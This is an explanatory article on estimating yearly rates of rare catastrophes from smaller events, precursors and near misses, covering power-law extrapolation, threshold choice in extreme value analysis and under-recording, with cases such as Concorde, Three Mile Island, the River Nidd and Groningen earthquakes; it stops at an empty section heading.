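# Estimating the risk of catastrophes from smaller incidents and near misses

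## What is being estimated, and what smaller events can add

Catastrophe risk estimation is the attempt to put a yearly rate on disasters that have rarely or never happened. Engineers do it for reactor meltdowns and airliner crashes, hydrologists for floods, insurers for hurricanes, and some political scientists for terrorist attacks. Because the worst events have the fewest examples, all these groups turn to more plentiful evidence: smaller accidents of the same kind, accidents that began and then stopped, and occasions when something came measurably close to going wrong.

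Decision-makers usually need to know the average number of events per year above some catastrophic size. A regulator can multiply that rate by the harm per event to get the average yearly loss, and compare it with the price of a safeguard. Calling an event "rare" is too vague for this purpose, because one event in 50 years and one in 5,000 years are both rare but justify very different spending.

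### What an empty record allows

If T years of records contain no event of the size in question, we can still estimate how high the true rate could be without making the empty record surprising. This is more useful than dividing zero events by T years, which gives a rate of zero that nobody should plan on.

If events arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, the number in T years follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives λT = 3.0, so λ is about 3/T, which is the Poisson bound for zero events. At any higher rate, more than 95% of T-year records would contain at least one event. For 40 years without an event, the bound is 3/40, or 0.075 a year, which is one event in about 13 years.

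Doctors use the same rule with patients in place of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. For n above 30, if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its probability could still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can therefore exclude only rates above 1 in 100.

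For catastrophes, the bound is weak. Lowering it to one event in 4,000 years would take 12,000 years without a catastrophe, all under the same conditions. A single catastrophe in the record does not help much either. One event in 40 years is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate from about 0.0006 to 0.14 a year, a range of more than 200 to 1.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

An invented data set illustrates the alternative. Over 40 years, record keepers have logged 1,000 events that each killed at least 10 people. About 100 of these killed at least 100, and 10 killed at least 1,000. None killed a million, and the analyst wants to estimate the yearly rate of events that kill at least a million.

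Severity is the size of an event on a stated scale, which here is the number of deaths. A car insurer might use the repair bill instead. The threshold, u, is 10 deaths, and an event above it is called an exceedance. The number of exceedances, k, is 1,000.

In this record every tenfold increase in severity leaves a tenth as many events. The tail exponent, α, describes that fall. If N(x) is the number of events with severity of at least x, then

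N(x) = k × (x/u)^(−α)

and here α = 1. Towns give an everyday case: a country with ten times as many towns above 10,000 people as above 100,000 has a tail exponent of 1 over that range, and a country with a hundred times as many has an exponent of 2. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more of the very large.

(Readers who go to the literature should check which exponent they are looking at. Many papers give the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one than the tail exponent, as an appendix to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) explains. Confusing the two would be a disaster for the estimate.)

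The extrapolation itself takes one line: 1,000 × (1,000,000/10)^(−1) = 0.01 events in 40 years, or 0.00025 a year.

| Deaths, at least | Events in 40 years | Events per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 25 | counted |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | counted |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 | counted |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.025 | formula |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | formula |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.00025 | formula |

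That is one event in 4,000 years, a rate 300 times lower than the Poisson bound. The difference matters to the regulator because events of this size would kill an average of at least 250 people a year at a rate of 0.00025 a year, and at least 75,000 at 0.075.

This gain comes entirely from the smaller events and an assumption called scale invariance, which is that one power law, with one exponent, holds from the smaller events up to the catastrophes. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses computer files as an example. File sizes are scale-invariant if doubling the size cuts the number of files to a quarter among both small and huge files. Human height is not scale-invariant, since many adults are taller than 1.5 metres but none are taller than 3 metres.

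Under a power law there is, in the words of *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, "no qualitative difference between large and small events". That is a statement about the statistics. Whether it is also true of whatever produces the events is a separate matter, and an estimate for a million deaths depends on it heavily. Even if the law does hold, small errors in the exponent grow on the way up. With α at 0.9 the answer is about 0.0008 a year and with α at 1.1 it is about 0.00008, a factor of ten apart. (In practice analysts often fit a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the exceedances, but the dependence on the exponent stays.)

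Smaller events also help to show that a risk has changed. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real change. If the rate of million-death events doubled from 0.00025 to 0.0005 a year, an analyst who waited for such an event before raising the alarm would have about a 2% chance of seeing one in the next 40 years, so the test's power would be 0.02. If 10-death events also doubled, from 25 to 50 a year, anyone counting them would notice within a year or so, because chance alone usually moves the yearly count by only about five either way. This works only if the small events change along with the large ones, so it would miss a top-only change, which makes only the largest events more frequent.

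### Three kinds of borrowing

Statisticians speak of borrowing when they use smaller or partial events to improve an estimate about larger ones. There are three kinds of borrowing, and each depends on a different assumption, so any one can fail while the other two remain valid.

The data set above illustrates borrowing from smaller harms, which assumes that one law holds across sizes. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) applied this approach to real records of 13,274 deadly terrorist events worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They estimated the probability that the period would contain at least one attack as deadly as that of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. They removed that attack before fitting so that it would not influence the estimate. They then resampled the remaining events many times, refitted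 the tail on each resample and averaged the resulting probabilities. Their power law held from about 10 deaths upwards, with a density exponent of 2.4 (a tail exponent of 1.4), and their overall estimate was 11–35%. The attack was therefore not a statistical anomaly, assuming it belonged to the same population as the other events.

That extrapolation was short. The September 11 attack was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest event in the record. In the invented data set, the tenth-largest event has about 1,000 deaths and the largest probably has somewhere near 10,000, so an estimate for a million deaths has to extrapolate to about a hundred times the largest observed event. Success at a factor of six is fairly weak evidence that the method would work at a factor of a hundred.

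The second kind uses accidents that stopped partway, and it assumes a known causal sequence. Its evidence is precursors, events that complete part of the sequence leading to an accident. A pan of oil that catches fire on the stove and burns itself out is a precursor of a house fire. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) describes an accident as the precursor, plus the aggravating factors that were missing, minus the safeguards that worked. To get the accident rate, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the precursor by the probability that the remaining steps would follow, usually with the help of an event tree, a diagram of the branching steps. If a valve fails once every two years and the remaining safeguards would all fail one time in 1,000, the accident rate is 0.0005 a year. The calculation doesn't use severity, so it doesn't need a power law. It does require a correct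 list of the steps and a reasonably accurate probability for each.

A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could have done so in slightly different circumstances. Corcoran's everyday example is a driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody. He treats near misses as a special kind of precursor, one in which little more was needed to cause serious harm. Precursors can also cause serious harm themselves. In January 2002 a woman died in a Connecticut operating room because she was given nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, and three days later another woman died in the same room in the same way. The first death was a precursor of the second, but it was not a near miss.

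Finally, estimating accident risk from measured closeness requires a continuous scale that ends in the accident. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that the standard near miss in aviation is a near collision between two aircraft. The gap between them can be computed from the radar track, and a gap of zero is a collision. An analyst with thousands of measured gaps can estimate how their frequency falls as they shrink, then extend the pattern to zero. This assumes that the pattern holds over the last few metres. Many accidents have no such scale. For example, it is hard to measure how close a surgeon came to picking up the wrong gas line.

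### Precursors that people recognised too late

It can be hard to decide which events to count as precursors, as the case of the supersonic airliner Concorde shows. On 25 July 2000, a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another aircraft five minutes earlier. The strip cut a tyre, a large piece of the tyre struck the wing, a fuel tank ruptured, and the leaking fuel caught fire. The aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

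The French accident investigators, the BEA, then searched the archives for earlier trouble with Concorde's tyres and landing gear. They found 57 tyre bursts or deflations since the aircraft entered service (*Concorde Accident Report*, 2022, copy kept by the FAA, the American aviation regulator). Foreign objects caused 19 of them. Twelve of the 57 damaged the wings or tanks, and six of those twelve penetrated a tank, but none ruptured a tank or started a fire.

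By the day before the crash, there had been 57 tyre bursts and no fires. At the 95% level, that record rules out only a chance of fire above about 5% per burst. Multiplying this limit by the number of bursts per year, 57/T, cancels the 57 and leaves 3/T, the same limit the empty record gave. Counting precursors therefore improves the estimate only when combined with outside knowledge, such as tests or physics, about the remaining steps to a catastrophe.

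In June 1979 a tyre burst as a Concorde took off from Washington, puncturing three fuel tanks. Fuel leaked at 4 kilograms a second before the crew landed safely. The manufacturer then studied tyre bursts and concluded that they were more likely and more harmful than assumed at certification. It also judged the risk of fire to be limited, because the holes were small, the debris could not ignite the fuel and the exhaust nozzles were too cool to do so. The airlines got stronger wheels and tyres and a system to detect under-inflated tyres. After further trials, Concorde's engineers decided that the underside of the wing needed no protection.

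Corcoran writes that the people who ran Concorde had the records and apparently did not "connect the dots". This seems a little harsh, because they had made many of the connections, though not the one that mattered in 2000. In the investigators' reconstruction, the impact deformed the tank wall and the displaced fuel helped to tear it open. According to the FAA copy of the report, nobody had seen that mechanism on a civil aircraft before. The six penetrations had been counted as steps towards a fire from a small leak, but the fire in 2000 came from a large leak.

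The relief valves that stuck open before the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 are a different sort of failure. A relief valve opens to let pressure out of the reactor's cooling system and should then close. At Three Mile Island it stayed open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the signs and cut back the flow of replacement water, and part of the core melted. Valves of this type had already stuck open nine times at plants built by the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. But Corcoran says that before the accident few if any reactor engineers would have believed that operators could fail to recognise a stuck valve, let alone reduce the water supply. Engineers who left the operators' mistake out of the sequence had no reason to see a stuck valve as the start of a meltdown.

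Some people had seen it, however. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that in September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the water level had risen in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. It also found that the supplier and the nuclear regulator had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. Tamuz describes a similar case in aviation. Analysts of confidential pilot reports noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent wake of Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The finding did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents.

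Hindsight therefore distorts the count of precursors as well as judgements of blame. For the Concorde crash, Corcoran finds about half a dozen recorded precursors and the investigators list 57 tyre events, but the number that fits the actual mechanism may well be zero. An analyst who lists precursors after the accident knows which details to look for, while one working beforehand can include only sequences that someone has thought of. Any other sequence adds nothing to the estimate, however often its first steps occur.

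## Choosing how low to set the threshold

The extrapolation to a million deaths started from 10 deaths because the invented record starts there. An analyst could instead discard every event below 100 deaths, or below 1,000, and extrapolate from the rest. A lower threshold makes the estimate more precise because it includes more events, but the added events are the least like a catastrophe and the ones record keepers most often miss.

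### Fitting a curve to the exceedances

Peaks over threshold is the method of fitting a tail model only to the exceedances. Events below the threshold have no influence on the shape of the fitted curve. Scarrott and MacDonald (2012), in *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification*, give a practical reason for leaving them out: different forces often drive extreme and ordinary events, so the ordinary ones carry little information about the tail. (This is an awkward remark for anyone who hopes to learn about catastrophes from small accidents, and it is the reason the threshold matters so much.)

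The choice of curve comes from a limit theorem that Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. The theorem concerns the amounts by which events exceed the threshold. If the distribution of these amounts, once rescaled, converges to a limit as the threshold rises towards the top of the size distribution, that limit is a generalised Pareto distribution. This is roughly the counterpart for extremes of the central limit theorem for averages, and it means an analyst can know the approximate form of the tail without knowing the full distribution of disaster sizes.

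Under the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that an exceedance passes the threshold u by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale, in deaths or dollars, and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with tail exponent α = 1/ξ, and severity has no upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and each further σ of severity cuts the number of events to about 37%. If ξ is negative, the largest possible event has size u − σ/ξ.

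Multiplying by the yearly number of exceedances, k/T, gives the rate of events above any severity x:

rate above x = (k/T) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

In the invented record, k/T is 25, ξ is 1 and σ is 10, so the bracket reduces to x/10. The rate above a million is 25/100,000, or 0.00025 a year, as before. The plain power law is the special case where σ equals ξu. When σ takes other values, the curve can bend just above the threshold before it straightens into a power law.

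If this distribution holds above u, it also holds above every higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a new scale of σ + ξ(v − u). This property is called threshold stability. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2024), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, prove it in a few lines. Divide the probability of passing v + y by the probability of passing v. Both have the form above with the same power, and the ratio simplifies to

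(1 + ξy/(σ + ξ(v − u)))^(−1/ξ)

Moving the threshold in the invented record from 10 to 100 therefore raises σ from 10 to 100 and leaves ξ at 1. Estimates of ξ at valid thresholds should differ only by chance. If the estimates drift steadily as the threshold rises, the lower thresholds are probably too low.

In practice the analyst works through these steps:

1. Choose a severity scale, and merge records that belong to one event. Collings, Murphy-Barltrop and colleagues (2025), in *Automated tail-informed threshold selection for extreme coastal sea levels*, used a four-day window so that one storm would not count as several floods.
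2. Choose a threshold u, and count the k exceedances in T years.
3. Estimate σ and ξ from the exceedances, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded severities most probable.
4. Put the estimates into the formula for the rate above x.
5. Repeat at other thresholds, and see how far the answer moves.

Anyone willing to assume a pure power law can replace the third step with the Hill estimator. It divides each exceedance by the threshold, takes the logarithm of each ratio, and averages the logarithms. The average estimates ξ, and its reciprocal estimates α.

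### What a lower threshold gains

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. It is about α/√k for the Hill estimate of α and about (1 + ξ)/√k for the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ in the generalised Pareto distribution, where k is the number of events above the threshold. Both formulas assume that events are independent and that the model holds exactly above the threshold. With a hundred times as many events, the standard error is ten times smaller.

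The logarithm of the rate contains α multiplied by ln(x/u), so an error in α has a larger effect the further x is above u. From 10 deaths to a million, ln(x/u) is 11.5. With 1,000 exceedances, the standard error of α is 0.032, so the standard error of the log rate is 0.36, plus a little for the chance variation in k. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about half the estimated rate to about double.

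| Threshold (deaths) | Exceedances, k | Standard error of α | Uncertainty factor | 95% interval for million-death events per year | Power to detect a fall in α from 1.0 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.00012 to 0.0005 | 94% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.00004 to 0.0015 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 76 | 0.000003 to 0.019 | 6% |

A higher threshold shortens the extrapolation: from 1,000 deaths to a million, ln(x/u) is only 6.9. But each tenfold rise in the threshold discards nine-tenths of the events, which loses much more precision than the shorter extrapolation gains. At a threshold of 1,000, the upper end of the interval is 0.019 a year, only four times lower than the 0.075 the analyst could have obtained from the empty record without fitting anything.

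These factors assume a pure power law. The generalised Pareto distribution has a second parameter to estimate, and at ξ = 1 its standard error for ξ is twice that of the Hill method. The same approximation then gives uncertainty factors of about 3.5, 21 and 900, and an estimate with an uncertainty factor of 900 provides almost no information.

A low threshold makes it easier to detect a change in the risk during the record, which may be the best argument for one when monitoring a risk. The power column gives the chance of detecting such a change. Suppose α was 1.0 in the first 20 years and 0.8 in the second 20, while events with at least 10 deaths stayed equally common. Million-death events would have become ten times as frequent, but the record would almost certainly contain none of them. The analyst can estimate α separately in each half and test the difference between the logarithms of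 the two estimates, which has a standard error of about √(4/k) if each half holds half the exceedances. At the 5% significance level, the test would detect the change 94% of the time with a threshold of 10 deaths, 20% of the time with a threshold of 100, and 6% of the time with a threshold of 1,000, which is barely above the 5% rate of false alarms when nothing has changed.

### What a lower threshold costs

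The theorem describes a limit that no real threshold reaches. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, point out that the generalised Pareto model is therefore always slightly wrong, however large the sample. Analysts who treat the model as exact wrongly conclude that their estimates are free of bias in large samples. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and collecting more events of the same kind does not reduce it.

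Suppose that the true exponent in the invented example is 1 up to 1,000 deaths and 1.2 beyond. The true rate of million-death events is then 0.25 × 1,000^(−1.2), or about 0.00006 a year (one every 16,000 years on average). An analyst who sets the threshold at 10 deaths has 1,000 events to fit, but 990 of them have fewer than 1,000 deaths. The estimated α is therefore still almost exactly 1, and the estimated rate is still about 0.00025 a year, four times too high. The 95% interval, 0.00012 to 0.0005, excludes the true rate.

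The same analyst could also understate the rate, which is the more dangerous mistake. If the true exponent above 1,000 deaths were 0.8, the rate would be about 0.001 a year, four times the analyst's estimate.

Raising the threshold to 1,000 removes the bias but leaves only 10 events. With an exponent of 1.2, one standard error then multiplies or divides the estimated rate by about 14, so the biased estimate from 1,000 events would usually be closer to the truth. The main problem with the biased estimate is that its interval is too narrow, so a reader would trust it to within a factor of 2. A threshold of 100 gives an estimate that is still about 3.4 times too high, but its interval is wide enough to include the true rate. That seems a decent compromise in this example, though only someone who knew about the change at 1,000 could be sure.

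The analyst could hardly detect the change from the data, because ten events with an exponent of 1.2 give an interval from about 0.5 to 1.9, which comfortably includes 1.

### Looking for a stable stretch

Analysts traditionally choose a threshold with a parameter stability plot. They estimate ξ at each of a series of thresholds, plot the estimates with their intervals, and take the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees with those at all the higher ones. This applies threshold stability directly, but it is hard to do well. Neighbouring estimates share much of their data, so they move together and can look stable when they are not. The intervals also widen as the threshold rises, until almost any value would agree with them.

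Scarrott and MacDonald use daily rainfall at Fort Collins, Colorado, to show how hard it is to choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.395 inches leaves more than 1,000 exceedances and gives ξ = 0.21, a heavy tail. At 0.85 inches, ξ falls to 0.13. At 1.2 inches, only 138 exceedances remain and ξ is 0.003, which is practically exponential. An analyst could defend either the lowest or the highest of these thresholds from the usual plots, but the two imply very different extreme storms.

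The Hill estimator works badly on the same rainfall data. With a threshold of 1.2 inches it gives α = 2.6, equivalent to ξ of about 0.38, although the generalised Pareto fit shows no power-law tail there. The Hill formula can only return positive values of ξ, so it gives a power law even when the data have none. People often choose a threshold using a graph of Hill estimates against the threshold, which one statistician has called the "Hill horror plot", according to Scarrott and MacDonald.

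The analyst can also plot the threshold against the mean excess, which is the average amount by which events above the threshold exceed it. Under the generalised Pareto distribution this plot is a straight line, so the analyst looks for the threshold above which it becomes straight. The method works only if ξ is below 1, because otherwise the theoretical mean is infinite and the largest event dominates the sample average. The invented record has ξ = 1, so the plot would be no use for it.

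Some analysts skip the plots and use a fixed rule, such as keeping the top 10% of the data or the largest √n of n observations. Neither rule involves checking whether the model fits. Applied to the 1,000 invented events, the 10% rule gives a threshold of 100 deaths and the square-root rule gives about 316. Scarrott and MacDonald call fixed-percentage rules theoretically inappropriate, though common.

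### Automatic methods

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published a widely used minimum-distance rule for power laws in 2009. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits α to the exceedances and finds the largest gap, across all severities, between the fraction of exceedances below that severity and the fraction the fitted power law predicts. The analyst then keeps the threshold whose largest gap is smallest. The gap may be large at a low threshold because the power law fits badly, and it tends to be large at a high one because the observed fraction rises in big steps when there are only a handful of events.

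This rule would not detect the exponent of 1.2 in the invented example. The change affects 1% of the events and shifts the cumulative fractions by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas chance alone typically produces a gap of about two percentage points in a sample of 1,000. The rule mainly checks the fit just above the threshold, because most exceedances lie there, but the extrapolation depends on the fit among the largest events.

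Murphy and colleagues choose the threshold with a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the data to imitate the effect of chance. For each candidate threshold, they draw 100 samples from the exceedances, each as large as the original set. They draw with replacement, so some events can appear more than once and others not at all. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to each sample and measure the gap between the severity in the sample and the severity on the fitted curve at 500 evenly spaced probabilities. They average the absolute gaps across all the probabilities and samples, and choose the threshold with the lowest average. The average is higher when the threshold is too low, because the curve fits poorly, and when it is too high, because the few remaining events produce a different curve in every sample.

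They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the correct threshold. In four main test cases, its typical error in locating the threshold was 1.2 to 7.7 times smaller than one leading method's and up to 11 times smaller than another's. It improved most on data whose density jumps at the correct threshold, which makes the threshold easy to find. The fourth case had no jump, and the method's typical error was 0.53 for a correct threshold of 1.0, against 0.54 and 0.63 for the competitors. Real accident records probably look more like the fourth case. Even there, the new method estimated very extreme values clearly better, because the thresholds it chose varied less from one data set to the next.

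### The River Nidd, and intervals that are too narrow

The standard hard case is a record of 154 storm peaks on the River Nidd in northern England, between 1934 and 1969, in which the flow exceeded 65 cubic metres a second. Murphy and colleagues report that the estimate of ξ is near 0.5 at low thresholds, which means a very heavy tail with α = 2 and no largest flood. At high thresholds it is near −0.5, which implies a maximum possible flow. An engineer designing a flood wall would draw opposite conclusions from the same record, depending on the threshold.

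Automatic selection narrows the range of answers but doesn't produce a single one. The bootstrap method chose a threshold of 67.1, which keeps nearly all the data, and gave ξ = 0.26 with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.46. A second method chose 65.1 and gave 0.20. A third failed unless the analyst gave it very few candidate thresholds, and then it chose 149.1 and gave −0.15, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.70. The second method's choice also depended on the list of candidates, and ranged from the bottom of the data to the 80th percentile. The bootstrap method's choice stayed within the bottom 3% of the data on every list tested.

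Analysts usually choose a threshold by one of these methods and then calculate an interval as if the threshold had been fixed in advance. The interval covers only chance error in σ and ξ. In the Nidd example, it would include the uncertainty in ξ at one threshold but leave out the much larger difference in ξ between thresholds.

Murphy and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 500 data sets of 1,000 values from their hardest case. They calculated nominal 95% intervals for a level that one value in 1,000 would exceed, and these contained the true level 83% of the time. For a level a hundred times rarer, the figure was 79%. To correct this, they use a double bootstrap, which resamples the whole data set 200 times, chooses a new threshold each time, and simulates the error in σ and ξ 200 times for each threshold. The resulting intervals were about 50–60% wider and contained the true level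 94–95% of the time. For the Nidd, the interval for the 1,000-year flood became about one and a half times as wide.

The double bootstrap did less well on data drawn from a normal distribution, the bell curve. The tail of that distribution approaches the generalised Pareto form so slowly that no threshold in a realistic sample is high enough. With 2,000 values and a level a hundred times rarer than the sample could show, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 51% of the time, and double bootstrap intervals 76%. The invented example involves the same hundredfold extrapolation, from 40 years of records to one event in 4,000 years. Intervals therefore need to allow for the choice of threshold, but they can still be too narrow if every available threshold gives a biased fit.

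### Recent work on threshold choice

Collings and colleagues, who include the bootstrap method's first author, Conor Murphy, have since criticised the method. They object to where it checks the fit. If the candidate threshold is the median of the data, half of the 500 comparison points fall between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These points hardly matter to someone planning for a once-a-century flood, yet they can determine which threshold is chosen.

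Their alternative, called TAILS, compares the data with the curve only in a fixed upper part of the record, whatever the candidate threshold. For sea levels, this part ran from the height that the water passes about four times a year, roughly the level of nuisance flooding, to the height it had passed ten times in the whole record. They applied TAILS and the bootstrap method to 417 tide gauges around the world with at least 40 years of good data. TAILS gave the higher threshold at every gauge. Its lowest threshold was the 90th percentile, compared with the 50th for the bootstrap method. A goodness-of-fit test that gives extra weight to the tail rejected the fitted curve at 89 gauges under the bootstrap method and at 17 under TAILS.

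Some of that improvement may be an artefact, because higher thresholds leave fewer exceedances, which gives the test less power to reject a bad fit. The individual cases are more persuasive. At Apalachicola, on Florida's hurricane coast, four of the historical sea levels lay outside the bootstrap method's 95% interval, and the TAILS curve followed them much better. At Fishguard in Wales, which has no hurricanes, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates, and the bootstrap method had the narrower interval at the rarest levels.

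TAILS fits the extremes more closely but gives more uncertain estimates, as Collings and colleagues acknowledge. They found that adding the two major Florida hurricanes of autumn 2024 to a tide record raised the estimated 500-year water level by 55 centimetres. An estimate that relies on the largest events will jump when another one occurs. They advise analysts to decide whether robustness or a close fit to the extremes matters more for the job at hand. For estimates of catastrophe, a close fit seems more important, provided that the analyst publishes the wider interval.

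Boulin and Haufs (2025), in *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*, had to choose a threshold for a forecasting competition. Teams estimated the frequency of extreme rainfall patterns from four simulated weather records, each 165 years long. For all six patterns, the estimate was large at very low thresholds, close to zero at intermediate ones, and fairly steady at high ones. An analyst who used an intermediate threshold would have concluded that the patterns almost never happen. Boulin and Haufs had no good way to choose a single threshold within the steady region, so for the final round they identified the region by eye and averaged the estimates across it. Their team won the preliminary round against ten others and finished in the top three in two of six categories.

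*Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) compares the bootstrap method and TAILS with several other procedures, including automated versions of the mean-excess plot and tests of whether ξ stays constant. It also tabulates how ξ changes between the 80th and 99th percentiles for distributions whose tails are not exactly generalised Pareto. Such distributions have no correct threshold, so an analyst can only look for one at which the remaining bias is small.

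### Small events that nobody recorded

The argument so far has assumed that the record includes every event above the threshold. But small accidents often go unrecorded, so the threshold has a second lower limit, the completeness level, which is the severity above which record keepers recorded nearly every event. A threshold below this level biases the estimate even if a single power law holds at all sizes.

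Suppose half the events with 10 to 100 deaths were missing from the invented record. It would then contain 450 of the 900 that happened, along with all 100 of the larger ones. The gap raises the share of large events, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. The Hill estimate of α falls from 1 to about 0.83, and the extrapolated rate of million-death events roughly quadruples, from 0.00025 to about 0.001 a year. The 95% interval, from about 0.00045 to 0.0022, again excludes the true rate.

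In this case, raising the threshold to 100 deaths fixes the problem. The estimate of α returns to 1 and the missing events no longer bias it, although the uncertainty factor rises to 6.

Real disaster records often have this problem. EM-DAT is a large international disaster database, and its documentation page *Specific Biases* acknowledges that the compilers probably miss a larger share of disasters that barely qualify for inclusion than of severe ones. It strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 when looking for trends. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* describes how the earlier data can mislead. The World Meteorological Organization counted 711 disasters in the database for 1970–1979 and 3,536 for 2000–2009, and described the difference as a fivefold increase in disasters. But the compilers only began collecting data systematically in 1973,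 and communications improved enormously over this period. Large disasters dominate the older records, and the number of reported disasters with fewer than 200 deaths rose steeply in the 1980s and 1990s. The total shows no clear increase from 2000 onwards.

Better recording can also make a tail appear to change. Suppose the record keepers in the invented example missed half the events with 10 to 100 deaths in the first 20 years and none in the second 20. The number of recorded events would rise from 275 to 500, and the estimated α would rise from 0.83 to 1.0. At a threshold of 10 deaths, the test for a change in α would give a significant result about 70% of the time, even though the true α had not changed. The 94% power at that threshold is therefore useful only if recording was equally good throughout.

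A useful check is to count large and small events separately. In this example, each half would have about 50 events with at least 100 deaths, but the second half would have twice as many smaller events as the first. Real changes can also produce that pattern, but if reporting improved at the same time, better reporting is the first explanation to rule out.

The completeness level also depends on the place and on how severity is measured. Our World in Data cites a study in which more than 40% of the disasters in EM-DAT between 1990 and 2020 had no estimate of monetary damage. Among African disasters from 2000 to 2019, only 13% had any recorded economic loss. A threshold high enough for deaths to be recorded reliably may therefore be far too low for economic losses. Records of heatwaves also seem to vary by country. EM-DAT lists 275 heatwaves from 2000 to 2024, and about a third occurred in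 seven countries, including Japan, India and the United States. Weather seems unlikely to explain this concentration, so heatwaves elsewhere are probably under-recorded.

### A threshold that falls as detection improves

A single threshold for a whole record has to be high enough for the years when recording was worst, so it discards good data from the better years. *Inference for extreme earthquake magnitudes accounting for a time-varying measurement process* (Varty, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using a threshold that changes over time.

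Gas extraction at the Groningen field in the Netherlands causes small, shallow earthquakes that damage buildings. An earthquake enters the catalogue only if several sensors detect it, and the Dutch meteorological institute added more and better sensors over the years. The institute estimated that the catalogue was complete down to magnitude 1.5 or lower for the whole period, and later studies estimated that it was complete to below 1.0 for 2014 to 2016. An analyst who used a fixed threshold of 1.5 would therefore discard every recorded earthquake between 1.0 and 1.5 from those later years, even though the catalogue was estimated to be complete in that range.

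At each moment, the best threshold is the higher of the current completeness level and the level above which the generalised Pareto model holds. Varty and colleagues chose their threshold with an earlier version of the bootstrap method, adapted to allow for magnitudes rounded to one decimal place.

They first measured the benefit in simulated catalogues of 1,000 earthquakes, in which sensors missed everything below magnitude 1.65 during the first half. In one such catalogue, a fixed threshold kept 181 earthquakes and a stepped threshold kept 582. Over 1,000 catalogues, the stepped threshold reduced the mean squared error of the estimated parameters by a factor of 9.6. Adding the same number of simulated earthquakes above 1.65 instead reduced it by a factor of only 4.2. However, the extra large earthquakes did more to narrow the intervals for the size of very rare earthquakes, so small events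 are a good supplement to large ones but not a replacement.

The same approach would help with the invented record if only its first 20 years were incomplete. The analyst could use a threshold of 100 deaths for those years and 10 for the rest, which keeps about 550 events. The uncertainty factor would be about 2.6, compared with 6 for a fixed threshold of 100, and the missing events would cause no bias.

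For the real 1995–2019 Groningen catalogue, the changing threshold more than doubled the number of usable earthquakes and made estimates of the largest magnitudes much more precise. It also gave Varty and colleagues enough data to test the Gutenberg–Richter law, the usual assumption that magnitudes follow an exponential distribution. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, this is equivalent to assuming that the energy released follows a power law. They found what they call the first compelling evidence from data that the law does not apply to these earthquakes.

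## Testing whether small and large events follow one law

At Groningen, the Gutenberg–Richter law failed among small earthquakes, where data were plentiful. Analysts cannot check the invented record in the same way between 10,000 and a million deaths, because it has few or no events in that range. They can still test the law over the sizes that have occurred and ask whether the cause of the events gives any reason to expect one law at every size.

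### Reasons to expect one law, and reasons to doubt it

Scale invariance is most plausible when the same process produces events of every size. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* proposes one such process, in which planners who work on a plot for longer can kill more people, but the authorities are also more likely to discover them. Suppose that potential deaths double every month, that the authorities stop half of the surviving plots every month, and that planned attack dates are spread evenly. After ten months, about one plot in 1,000 survives, and it can kill about 1,000 times as many people as at the start, so α is 1. In general, if potential deaths grow as e^(gt) and the surviving share shrinks as e^(−ht), then α = h/g. The power law continues as long as both rates stay constant.

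Extrapolating from small events to large ones can fail if the large events have a different cause. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (Reich and Porter, 2013) gives the example of rain in the southern United States. Thunderstorms produce most of the rainfall record, but tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so it is questionable to infer the extremes from the rest of the record.

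Physical limits also end power laws. A wildfire cannot burn more forest than there is, and a disaster cannot kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive. Earthquakes are limited by the finite energy that the movement of the Earth's plates supplies. The Gutenberg–Richter law puts the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m at 10^(a − bm), with b usually near 1, so each extra unit of magnitude leaves about a tenth as many. Each unit also means about 32 times as much energy, which makes the tail exponent for energy about 0.67. With an exponent below 1, the rarer, larger earthquakes release more energy in total than the smaller ones. Without an upper limit on magnitude, the total would be infinite, so the law must overestimate the number of earthquakes above some magnitude.

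### The hold-out test

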